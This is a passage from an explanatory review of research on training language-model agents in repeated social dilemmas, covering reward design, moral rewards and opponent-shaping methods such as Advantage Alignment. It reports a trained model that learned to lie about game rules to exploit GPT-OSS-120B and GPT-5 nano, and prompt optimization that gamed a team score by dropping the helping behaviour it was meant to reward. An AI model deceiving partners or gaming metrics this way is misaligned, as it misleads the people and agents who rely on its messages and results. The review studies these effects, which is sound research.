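Their first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions labelled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without exchanging messages. In each round, the program assigns every type of item a value of 1 or 10 points for each player, and both players see all the values. At least one type is worth more to one player than to the other, and the items have the same total value for both. The players claim items simultaneously, and the program divides the items by the same proportional rule as in Trust-and-Split.

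For example, a hat might be worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, a book 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a ball 10 to both. The cooperative division gives Alice the hats, Bob the books and each of them five balls, for 150 points each. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything, for 105 points. But if Bob makes the cooperative claim and Alice claims everything, she gets about 172 points and he gets 83. Claiming everything never lowers a player's score in that round, so the game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

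The third game was Trust-and-Split, with private hands and single messages. The table compares the incentives in the three games, using the example above for Split No-Comm. The Trust-and-Split figures average over winning and losing hands and assume honest messages. When both players have been cooperating, restraint is better for a player than greed only if the partner is more likely to cooperate after restraint than after greed. The last column shows how much more likely the partner must be to do so.

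| Game | Both restrained | Greedy, partner restrained | Restrained, partner greedy | Both greedy | Reaction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 67 points |
| Split No-Comm | 150 | 172 | 83 | 105 | 33 points |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 52.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 10 points |

The reactions are in percentage points. In Trust-and-Split, a player who is greedy toward a restrained partner gains only 2.5 points a round, while the partner loses 25. The measured gain in the pairings reported earlier was only 0.7 points.

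All the models nevertheless ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their average rewards started above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy level before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma went straight to greedy play.

In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed as much as possible of every item, including items their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then claimed all ten coins. Having the models play some games against stored earlier copies of themselves made no noticeable difference.

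The Trust-and-Split result is the most surprising of the three, because even a weak tendency to punish greed would have made restraint the better strategy. The models may have hardly reacted to their partner's earlier claims, or they may never have cooperated consistently enough for a reaction to matter. Measuring how the models respond to a greedy claim before any game training would help distinguish these explanations.

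Once both players claim every coin regardless of what they hear, whether a message is honest no longer affects the sender's score. Training for points then doesn't push the models to change what they say about their hands, so their honest messages don't show that some cooperation survived.

### Learning to exploit a frozen model

Honesty was less durable when the partner acted on what it was told. Piche and colleagues trained the small Qwen model against the frozen GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split, and the Qwen model learned to exploit the larger model in three runs with different random seeds.

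In a published example, the trained model misstated which hand beats which and so claimed the role of the player who values the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim and the proposed split of the coins. This lie should have been easier to catch than one about a private hand, because anyone who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors can check it. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic but did not consider whether its opponent might be deceiving it. It was running at low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold at higher effort.

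The game's rules create the incentive for this lie. If the trained model holds rock and its opponent holds paper, each coin is worth 1 point to the trained model and 10 to its opponent. If both claim all ten coins, the trained model gets 5 points and the opponent gets 50. If the trained model persuades its opponent that rock wins and the opponent claims nothing, the trained model gets 10 points and the opponent gets none. Lying earns the trained model 5 more points and leaves its opponent with 50 fewer, but training on individual reward takes into account only the trained model's gain.

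Piche and colleagues repeated the experiment against GPT-5 nano, a small proprietary model from OpenAI. The trained model did badly at first, began to exploit its opponent after about 150 training steps, and exploited it more as training continued. It sometimes used the same false claim about the hands. They ran only one seed because access to GPT-5 nano cost about $300. The result therefore shows that such exploitation is possible, but not how reliably training produces it. The published conversations are examples, so they don't show how much of the gain came from lying and how much from greedy claims.

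GPT-5 nano cooperated least of the 25 models that Affonso tested, so its losses in Trust-and-Split probably came more from acting on false messages than from a general tendency to share.

The experiments with frozen opponents are weaker evidence about cooperation than the self-play experiments, because if a frozen opponent doesn't retaliate within a game, greed is the best response to it. The frozen-opponent experiments do show that training for individual reward can teach a small model to deceive without anyone asking it to, and that much larger models may fail to notice the deception.

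### How much cooperation the models had to lose

The evidence that training erodes cooperation that a model already had comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players can average 1 point each only if both defect in every round, so a fall in reward to that level means that cooperation has disappeared. In the division games, Llama and Gemma showed no clear cooperation at the start, so training may have taught them how to play rather than made them less willing to share.

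The cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may also have been just a preference for one label. A model with that preference does not react to its partner, so the calculation above implies that naive training will lead it to defect. This does not show what naive training would do to a model that cooperates because it expects cooperation in return.

Even before any game training, instruction-tuned models may cooperate less than their pretrained bases, and they also respond more to incentives. In the public goods games of Liu and colleagues, every player, including the contributor, receives a fixed fraction of each point contributed. When this fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.4, average contributions by the base models barely changed, from 60% to 57%, while contributions by the supervised models fell from 43% to 34%. Training such a model on games may strengthen a sensitivity to payoffs that earlier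 training has already produced.

Piche and colleagues used the same algorithm to train the cooperators described earlier, but rewarded them on summed payoffs, so reinforcement learning does not make models greedy under every reward. The individual reward must therefore account for much of the difference in Trust-and-Split.

The instruction in the Split No-Comm prompt to maximize one's own points does not fully explain the greedy play either. Two players who show restraint throughout a game each earn more than two greedy players, so greedy play is a poor way for the pair to follow that instruction. The models learned what raised each player's score while the other player's behavior stayed the same.

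### Larger groups and larger models

Piche and colleagues' experiments involve two players, but the mathematical argument also applies to larger groups. In the three-player public goods game where each contributed point returns 0.6 points to every player, a player who raises their own chance of contributing changes their payoff at a rate of −0.4, whatever the others do. If all three raise it together, each player's payoff changes at a rate of +0.8. Retaliation is also less precise in this game than between two players, because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts the other contributor.

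Training only an adapter is also unlikely to explain the result by itself, since training all the weights on the same individual payoffs would create the same incentive. Using an adapter could still affect how quickly the models become greedy and which other behaviors change.

Model size is a more serious limitation, as none of the trained models had more than about 8 billion parameters. A larger model might remember who defected, explain in its message why it is retaliating, and return to cooperation once its partner does. Such a model could react strongly enough to its partner's choices at the start of training that both players would get more reward from cooperating than from defecting. The argument from the payoffs doesn't rule this out, and the experiments with small models can't show how often it would happen.

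### Results from other experiments

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi reached a similar result with a different method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and updated each copy separately. They used proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm that trains an additional component to estimate expected returns. Each game lasted twenty rounds, and the prompt included both players' last moves, so the models had enough information to play tit-for-tat. With all five random seeds, the pairs ended in mutual defection and averaged 1.00 point per player per round.

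Because the two studies agree, it is less likely that the result depends on GRPO or shared weights. They don't show that it holds for capable models, since gemma-2-2b-it is even smaller than the models Piche and colleagues used. Garcia Segura and colleagues also had gemma-2-2b-it choose between single letters without writing out its reasoning, so it couldn't negotiate or explain a threat.

They also tested two games with different incentives. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who goes after a hare is sure of a small reward. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who is certain to hunt the stag. Even so, 90% of the runs ended with both players hunting hares. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to do the same, so doubt about the partner can prevent cooperation. Naive training can thus miss a cooperative outcome even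 without the prisoner's dilemma's temptation to defect against a cooperating partner.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash. In each pair of naive learners, one learned to always swerve and the other to always go straight. They avoided the crash, which is the worst outcome, but received unequal payoffs. Training for individual reward therefore does not always lead to the worst result for the group, and findings from the prisoner's dilemma do not necessarily apply to every mixed-motive game.

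Selfish training also left the models open to exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues had a naive learner play the prisoner's dilemma against an agent trained to influence its opponent's learning. That agent averaged 3.96 points per round, while the naive learner averaged 0.10, less than it would have earned under mutual defection. The naive learner kept adjusting to its opponent's recent behavior, and the opponent used this to keep it cooperating.

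Weis and colleagues report the clearest contrary result. They trained small sequence models against a mix of learning partners and fixed strategies, and the models learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even though each maximized only its own payoff. One of the two learning methods was the standard, naive one, which treats the other agents as part of the environment. This method can therefore lead to cooperation if the partners are varied enough.

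The same experiments also support part of the case for erosion. When the models trained only against another learner, without the fixed strategies, they collapsed into mutual defection. They also did so when the experimenters told them at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced, so that they did not have to infer it from the partner's moves. The results held across ten random seeds.

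The results of Weis and colleagues narrow the claim that self-interested training erodes cooperation. The evidence for that claim is strongest for small models that learn only against similar learners and are rewarded only for their own points. However, Weis and colleagues did not train language models, and their agents did not start with cooperative habits from human text. Researchers still need to test directly whether training with varied partners would preserve a language model's cooperation or replace it with a more calculating kind.

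## The case that the reward decides whether cooperation survives

The models that learned to play greedily in Piche and colleagues' experiments were rewarded only for their own scores. Their greed may therefore be due more to that reward than to reinforcement learning itself. If generous replies earned more reward than selfish ones, the same algorithm would make generous replies more likely. On this view, reinforcement learning has no selfish tendency of its own, and designers who want cooperative models need to reward cooperation.

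### Mixing in the other player's score

The simplest such reward adds some multiple of the partner's score to the player's own:

reward = own score + λ × partner's score.

With λ = 0, the reward is the player's own score. With λ = 1, it is joint welfare. With λ = −1, it is the player's lead over its partner, which makes the game zero-sum.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a player who becomes more likely to cooperate changes its own expected score at the rate −(1 + q) and its partner's at the rate 4 − q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. The reward therefore changes at the rate

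−(1 + q) + λ(4 − q).

When λ = 1, this equals 3 − 2q, the same always-positive sum as in the earlier argument about shared weights. The table shows the push toward cooperation for several values of λ.

| λ | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 |

When λ is above two-thirds, a player gets more reward by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so cooperation does not require a reward that weights both players equally. When λ is below one-quarter, a player always gets more by defecting. Between these values, a player gets more by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator, which is the reverse of reciprocity. At λ = 0.5, two copies with shared weights would settle at cooperating two-thirds of the time. Two separately trained models would more likely split, with one cooperating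 and the other defecting, as naive learners did in the game of chicken.

The four sample games used earlier to illustrate GRPO show the same reversal. When the two players' scores are summed, the return is 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 5 for each of the two mixed outcomes. Cooperation then has an average advantage of +1.33 and defection −1.33, compared with −1 for cooperation and +1 for defection under individual scores.

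When all agents work for the same owner, a shared reward is an obvious choice. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to summarize Reddit posts together, one briefly and the other in detail. Both received the same reward, which scored the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words. The trained pair reached 94.5% on the normalized reward scale, compared with 22% to 37% for untrained models in various arrangements. Most of the gain came from getting the lengths right. The experiment shows that models can learn to coordinate under a shared reward. It doesn't show that a shared reward can overcome an incentive to defect, because neither model could gain at the other's expense.

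### Deal or No Deal under three rewards

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, compared λ = 0, 1 and −1 in Deal or No Deal, a game where players have conflicting interests. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows only how much the items are worth to itself. After exchanging messages, each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists don't add up exactly to the available items, both players score zero.

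Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune. Two copies played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that had earned above-average rewards. They repeated this up to ten times. Filtered behavior cloning, as this method is called, is cruder than the policy gradient because it trains the model to imitate the better games without discouraging what it did in the worse ones.

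The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement and the share that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, in which neither player could get more without the other getting less.

| | λ = 0, before | λ = 0, after | λ = 1, before | λ = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a copy | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Agreement with a person | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal with a copy | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
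| Pareto-optimal with a person | 8.9% | 49.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

The gains carried over to human partners, whom Liao and colleagues recruited online and paid by the point. With them, the model's average reward rose from 0.8 to 4.9 points for λ = 0, and from 4.6 to 11.6 for λ = 1, where the reward includes both players' points.

Agreement rose about as much under the selfish reward as under the shared one. Even a selfish player has a reason to agree, because a player who fails to reach a deal gets nothing. Joint welfare was also similar. Playing with copies of themselves, models trained with the selfish reward (λ = 0) averaged 11.6 points per pair and those trained with the shared reward (λ = 1) averaged 12.1, out of a best possible average of 15. A selfish reward thus does little harm to cooperation in a game where players need each other's consent.

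The choice of λ had a clearer effect on the conversations. With λ = 1 they grew longer, and the models often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. With λ = 0 the conversations became shorter and less varied. But Liao and colleagues changed the instructions along with the reward, so the reward may not account for all the difference.

Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules. Before training, the model made formal errors in 14% of games with λ = 0 and in 56% with λ = 1, compared with less than 1% afterwards. The share of messages or proposals that misstated values, asked for items that didn't exist or contradicted an earlier agreement also fell, from 27% to 6% and from 24% to 4%. When Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on successful games generated by GPT-4, it scored 5.5 points with λ = 0 and 11.3 with λ = 1, and self-play then added little.

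With λ = 0 and human partners, the models learned to complete deals but not to negotiate better ones. The correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 across games that ended in agreement. The rise from 6.8% agreement is therefore weak evidence of greater willingness to cooperate, because the untrained model could barely play.

When trained with λ = −1, the model reached agreements with itself more often, but it did so by listing the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. The lists still matched because both copies made the same mistake. In preliminary games with people, about 95% of negotiations failed, and the model did not improve against GPT-4. Liao and colleagues explain that so few early games ended in a valid deal that training amplified an accidental habit. This limits the claim that the reward decides the outcome, since training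 can only reinforce behavior that the model already sometimes produces.

### Rewarding a moral norm

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, where they changed the reward but not the prompt. They used proximal policy optimization to train gemma-2-2b-it, the small Google model also used in the opponent-shaping experiments, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. They called the actions "action1" and "action2". In every prompt, they asked the model which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward favored something else.

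Tennant and colleagues took two of their rewards from moral philosophy. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, or λ = 1. The deontological reward enforces a norm against defecting on someone who has just cooperated. It is −3 for each violation and zero otherwise, whatever the players score. They also trained some models only on the model's own points, and others on those points plus the deontological penalty. The table shows how much more reward a player gets in the current round by defecting than by cooperating.

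| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | +1 | +1 |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 |
| Own points and deontological penalty | −2 | +1 |

When trained against tit-for-tat, the models mostly learned to behave as expected from these numbers. They learned to defect when the reward was their own points, while the utilitarian reward produced mutual cooperation. Under the deontological reward, they almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. They also came to cooperate more generally, although that reward is the same for both actions after the partner defects. With the combined reward, they cooperated about half of the time but still avoided defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Results were similar when two models learned at the same time, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian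 and combined rewards.

Steady defection is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat, even for a selfish player. The models trained on a selfish reward probably chose it because the reward scored each move only by the points from that round. Retaliation came a round later, so it did not count against the defection that provoked it. The number of rounds the reward covers can therefore matter as much as whose points it includes.

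Tennant and colleagues also found that a moral reward could at least partly undo selfish training in a small model. They rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then gave them a moral reward for another 500. During this second phase, the models only partly gave up defection, and they cooperated less than models that had received a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests the two groups played similarly, though the retrained models still did somewhat worse by the standards of the moral rewards.

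To see what the models had learned, Tennant and colleagues had them play four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological models still rarely defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian models cooperated almost regardless of the game or the opponent's last move. They did badly in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation gives each only 1. A model that had learned to maximize the players' combined score would have defected in that game. These models seem to have learned to pick the cooperative action, which happened to maximize the combined score in the game they trained on.

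The models' choices may have depended partly on where the actions appeared in the payoff table. When Tennant and colleagues reversed both the rows and the columns of the table, the selfishly trained models appeared more cooperative than the morally trained ones. Swapping the meanings of the original labels also changed the models' behavior. The models answered with a single label and wrote no reasoning, which probably made them more likely to rely on these cues.

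Rewards can also shift choices outside matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to train models on written moral dilemmas. Utilitarian and deontological rewards moved the models toward answers that fit each framework, even on dilemmas unlike those in training, but a reward based on virtue ethics worked less well. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that agents in games with hidden roles learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

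### Cooperators that anyone can exploit

Other agents can easily exploit a model that has learned to maximize joint welfare. In the Trust-and-Split pairings described earlier, the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed scores earned nearly the maximum with each other but only 17.5 points a round against greedy agents. The utilitarian models of Tennant and colleagues were also exploitable because they kept cooperating whatever their opponent did.

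This vulnerability follows from the reward. A cooperator and a greedy player together earn about 13 points a round more than two greedy players, so an agent rewarded for the total does better by giving in to a greedy partner than by becoming greedy too. With λ = 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, the push toward cooperation is three times as strong against a constant defector as against a constant cooperator. Lowering λ does not help, because no value of λ makes it better, in a single round, both to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector.

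Defenders of reward design can answer that retaliation may raise the total over several rounds if it persuades the partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of retaliation against a defector lowers the pair's total by 3 points, and each later round of restored cooperation raises it by 1. Retaliation therefore raises the total only if it restores cooperation for more than three rounds. In Trust-and-Split, retaliation lowers the total by about 13 points and each restored round raises it by about 32, so one restored round is enough. Agents trained on summed scores could learn to retaliate there, but only by playing against partners who are sometimes greedy and respond to punishment. Piche and colleagues trained their agents by self-play, where both players had the same cooperative reward and there was soon little greed to punish.

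A designer can also directly reward how a model responds to its partner's behavior. The combined reward of Tennant and colleagues penalizes defection after the partner has cooperated and rewards it after the partner has defected. Their purely deontological reward does not specify how to treat defectors. Models trained with it came to prefer cooperation in general during training, but in later tests they mostly defected after their opponent had defected.

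### Team success without helping

A reward for the team's result can also fail to reward the cooperative act that was supposed to produce it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which each of two agents chooses among options whose values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up the chance to earn a reward on its own task. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose the most valuable safe option.

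The overall score is the average of the agents' rewards. Each agent can receive 0.35 for its own task, 0.15 for choosing correctly and 0.50 for team success, and loses 0.10 if it looks up the other agent's unsafe option.

| What both agents do | Score per agent |
|---|---|
| Help each other, then choose correctly | 0.55 |
| Do their own tasks, then choose wrongly | 0.35 |
| Do their own tasks, then choose correctly without help | 1.00 |

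Malenfant deliberately made the last outcome possible. In the main version of the game, the option with the highest visible value is always the unsafe one. The instructions don't mention this, but a learner that sees the results of many games can discover it.

He then used GEPA, which improves a model's prompt without changing its weights. The model reviews records and scores from its own games and proposes better instructions. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but agents went from paying to help at 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. All three optimized prompts included a rule to treat the highest-value option as unsafe and take the next best.

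The rule failed when the pattern changed. Team success with the optimized prompts fell to 12.5% when the visible values no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero when the option with the lowest value was the unsafe one. With its original prompt, the same model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games, respectively, mostly by helping. Someone who looked only at team success in the original game would have concluded that optimization had made the agents better at cooperating.

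One reply is that the fault lay with the reward, because the optimizer did what was rewarded. Choosing correctly without help scored 1.00, while helping scored 0.55. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 complicate this explanation. All three of its optimized prompts reached 100% team success, but one had the agents help at every opportunity and the other two almost never. When the pattern changed, the prompt that relied on helping still achieved 100%, while the other two collapsed as Muse's had. The same model and reward thus produced both cooperation and a shortcut, so the outcome also depended on which solution the search happened to find.

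These results come from changing prompts, and training a model's weights on the team score might produce different ones. Malenfant did train the weights of several open models, some to imitate scripted examples of helping and some with rewards for matching prescribed actions. Imitation raised SmolLM3-3B's team success rate from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned to pay for information in about 75% of cases but seldom passed it on, and its team success rate stayed below 1%. None of these runs tests whether a model trained by reinforcement learning on the team score would find the shortcut.

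Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, rewards an agent for helping only if the help improves the result. It replays each game with and without the help, and varies the unsafe option without changing anything visible, so that no rule based on visible values can always work. With prompts optimized using CREDIT, Muse helped at every opportunity and the team always succeeded, whichever pattern the game followed. The remedy worked less well for smaller models. OLMo-7B paid for the information 99% of the time in the original game, but its team succeeded in only 42% of games. CREDIT also requires a designer who knows which act counts as help and can replay the game without it, which is much harder outside a purpose-built game.

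### Who chooses the reward

A single developer can give all its agents a shared reward. Agents that work for different owners pose a harder problem, because each owner chooses its own agent's reward. Based on the scores from Trust-and-Split, that choice is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If both owners start with the summed reward and one switches to the selfish reward, that owner gains less than a point a round and the other loses more than 32. If both switch, each ends up about 22 points worse off.

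Owners could avoid this problem by agreeing on how to divide the proceeds. Malenfant calculated how large a share of the team's reward a helper must receive for helping to benefit the helper. With a scripted partner that always makes good use of the help, the share must exceed 35% plus the fee, so at a fee of 0.10 it must exceed 45%. An equal split is enough at that fee but not at 0.20, even though the team still gains from the help.

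Malenfant tested this with models whose prompts stated the payoffs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions where helping left it worse off, although it answered questions about the payoffs correctly. A contract that divides the reward well could get a model like Sol to help, while Fable 5 would help without one. He did not train either model on these payoffs, so it is unknown whether Fable 5 would still make itself worse off to help after being trained for its own score.

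## The case that training can produce reciprocity

An owner who trains an agent on a shared reward depends on other owners doing the same. Owners may be able to avoid this problem by keeping the selfish reward and changing how the training treats other players. If the training accounts for how a partner responds, an agent could learn to cooperate because its partner cooperates in return, and to stop when its partner stops. Researchers have produced such agents from a small language model in two-player games, although in some games a quarter of the training runs failed. Agents trained with related methods have also learned to exploit their partners.

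### Influencing what the other player learns

Naive training treats the partner's weights as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, dropped that assumption. Their method, LOLA, was the first form of opponent shaping. The two methods maximize different quantities:

naive learning: V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' weights, V₁ is the first player's expected return, and Δθ₂ is the next training step the second player would take as a naive learner. That step depends on how the first player behaves, so the first player can change its own weights to influence it. LOLA therefore adds a term to the naive update:

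(effect of the partner's weights on one's own return) × (effect of one's own weights on the partner's training step).

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this term favors reciprocity. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, and let r be how much more likely the player is to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after it defects. The partner's incentive to cooperate is then roughly r(4 − q) − (1 + p), which rises with r at the rate 4 − q. The player's payoff rises with q at the rate 4 − p. The added term therefore pushes r up in proportion to (4 − p)(4 − q). This product is always between 9 and 16, so the term strengthens the player's reciprocity however often the two currently cooperate.

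In a one-shot game, the player has no later round in which to respond. Cooperating more would only make defection more profitable for the partner, and the added term becomes −(4 − p), which pushes the player further toward defection. This kind of shaping can therefore lead to reciprocity only when the game is repeated.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on simple players, each with a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly ended in tit-for-tat. A player also earned more by switching from naive learning to LOLA, so a selfish owner would have a reason to adopt it.

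LOLA is impractical for language models. It needs the partner's weights, or an estimate of them from the partner's behavior, and Piche and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner. When both players use it, each wrongly treats the other as naive while trying to influence it, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behavior. *AI Finds A Way* describes a later method, M-FOS, that needs no explicit model of the opponent. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole learning process as a longer game in which each move is a change of policy.

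### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a much cheaper method. They assume that the partner tries to maximize its own return and chooses actions more often when they have higher expected returns. A player can then influence its partner by making some of the partner's actions more rewarding than others, with no need to predict changes in the partner's weights. In practice, the method only changes the advantage, the number that scales each update. In round t, the new advantage is

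A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] × A₂(t).

- A₁(t) is the model's own advantage in the current round, which is all that naive training uses.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the partner's return from this round onward is better than the baseline.
- The sum in brackets adds up the model's own advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has recently gone well for the model and negative if it has gone badly.
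- γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes older rounds count for less.
- β sets the weight of the added term. When β is zero, the method is the same as naive training.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 and divided all points by 5. Suppose that, on this scale, cooperating now gives the model an advantage of −0.2 and its partner +0.6, while defecting reverses both signs. If the partner has been generous, the model might have had an advantage of +1 in each of the last two rounds. The sum in brackets is then 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and multiplying it by βγ gives 0.77. If the partner has been selfish and those advantages were −1, the result is −0.77.

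| Partner's recent play | Model's move | Own advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Cooperate | −0.2 | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| Generous | Defect | +0.2 | −0.46 | −0.26 |
| Selfish | Cooperate | −0.2 | −0.46 | −0.66 |
| Selfish | Defect | +0.2 | +0.46 | +0.66 |

Naive training would reinforce defection against both partners. With the added term, training reinforces cooperation with the generous partner and defection against the selfish one.

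The numbers 0.77 and −0.77 are weights on the partner's score, like λ in a mixed reward, but they change with the history of the game. In the example, the weight is above two-thirds after generous play, which favors cooperation, and below one-quarter after selfish play, which favors defection. A fixed λ cannot favor cooperation in the first case and defection in the second.

The sum in brackets reflects only how well the game has gone for the model, whatever the reason. If the model did well by exploiting its partner, the sum is still positive, and training reinforces moves that help the partner.

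Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's added term has a similar form under certain technical conditions. They also prove that their own term is zero when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in every round is such an equilibrium, so the term does not change the behavior of two players who always defect. The method therefore depends on players who still cooperate some of the time when training begins.

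Advantage Alignment trained small neural networks to play close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues also tested it in a game where seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploitative agents. The copies scored 1.63 on a normalized scale, while no other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

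Reciprocity is harder to direct in groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two players, in which the same sum of the model's past advantages multiplies every other player's advantage. If one of six partners takes too much and the model does badly as a result, the added term pushes the model to act against all six. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), which proposes another way to train reciprocity, considers only two-player games because a defection there can come from only one other player.

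### Results with a language model

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with its own points as the reward. They ran eight random seeds for each game and used stored earlier copies of the model as some of the opponents. The algorithm needs both players' advantages during training, which are easy to get in self-play because one developer runs both sides. After training, the model receives only its own prompt.

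In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models earned close to 3 points per round, the score for full cooperation, both with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table shows average points per round in the two division games.

| Game | Partner | Trained model | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
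| Split No-Comm | Copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| | Always cooperates | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| | Always greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| | Trained on summed scores | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| | Trained naively | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training closed around 60% of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation in Split No-Comm, and slightly more in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, two greedy players earn 82.5 points each, about 65% of the maximum joint welfare, while the score of 109.8 after training is about 86%.

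These averages include both successful and failed runs. In each division game, two of the eight seeds ended at the greedy payoff. The other six averaged roughly 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, about 93% of the maximum in both.

In the failed runs, Piche and colleagues found that the probabilities the model assigned to its text while playing no longer matched those the algorithm used to update it, and that the model increasingly broke the required format. The failures may therefore reflect unstable training more than any advantage of playing greedily.

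In the published games, the successful models punished greed briefly and then forgave it. In one game of Split No-Comm, after the partner took too much in round 2, the model made greedy claims in rounds 3 and 4 and later returned to cooperation. Piche and colleagues also told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation meant in each game. These instructions worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the division games, so training added something that the instructions did not.

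The models took advantage of partners who never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points against an unconditional cooperator, whose own score fell to 102.7. One would expect this from training on individual reward, because exploiting a partner who tolerates everything carries no penalty. The models had learned to respond to what their partners would tolerate rather than to share fairly.

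Two owners deciding how to train their agents faced a prisoner's dilemma when the options were summed and selfish rewards. The Trust-and-Split results show that the choice becomes a stag hunt when the options are a reciprocating agent and a greedy one. If the other owner's agent reciprocates, an owner gets 41.6 points with a reciprocating agent and 30.0 with a greedy one. If the other agent is greedy, the owner gets 26.2 points with a reciprocating agent and 27.5 with a greedy one. Reciprocating is therefore the better choice if the owner thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that the other agent reciprocates. Greed becomes more attractive if there are many unconditional cooperators, since greedy agents earned 50.6 points against them.

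### A new learner's best response

Scores against fixed partners don't show whether a model trained against the reciprocating models could learn to exploit them. To test this, Piche and colleagues froze the reciprocating models and used naive training to train a new Qwen model against them in Trust-and-Split. With the same method, a new model had already learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Against the reciprocating models, the new Qwen model learned to cooperate, on average across eight seeds, and found no way to earn more by exploiting them.

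Naive training can therefore teach cooperation when the partner responds to greed by taking more for itself. In Trust-and-Split, even a fairly weak response is enough. But the test covers only one learning method and opponents that started from the same small model. A more capable opponent might find lies or arguments that these did not.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, include a similar test in training. They train a network to decide how an agent should update its policy, repeatedly train new opponents to exploit the resulting agent, and then train the network further against those opponents. The trained network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs and has no access to the opponent's weights or rewards. In a tournament of shaping methods, it had the best average and self-play scores.

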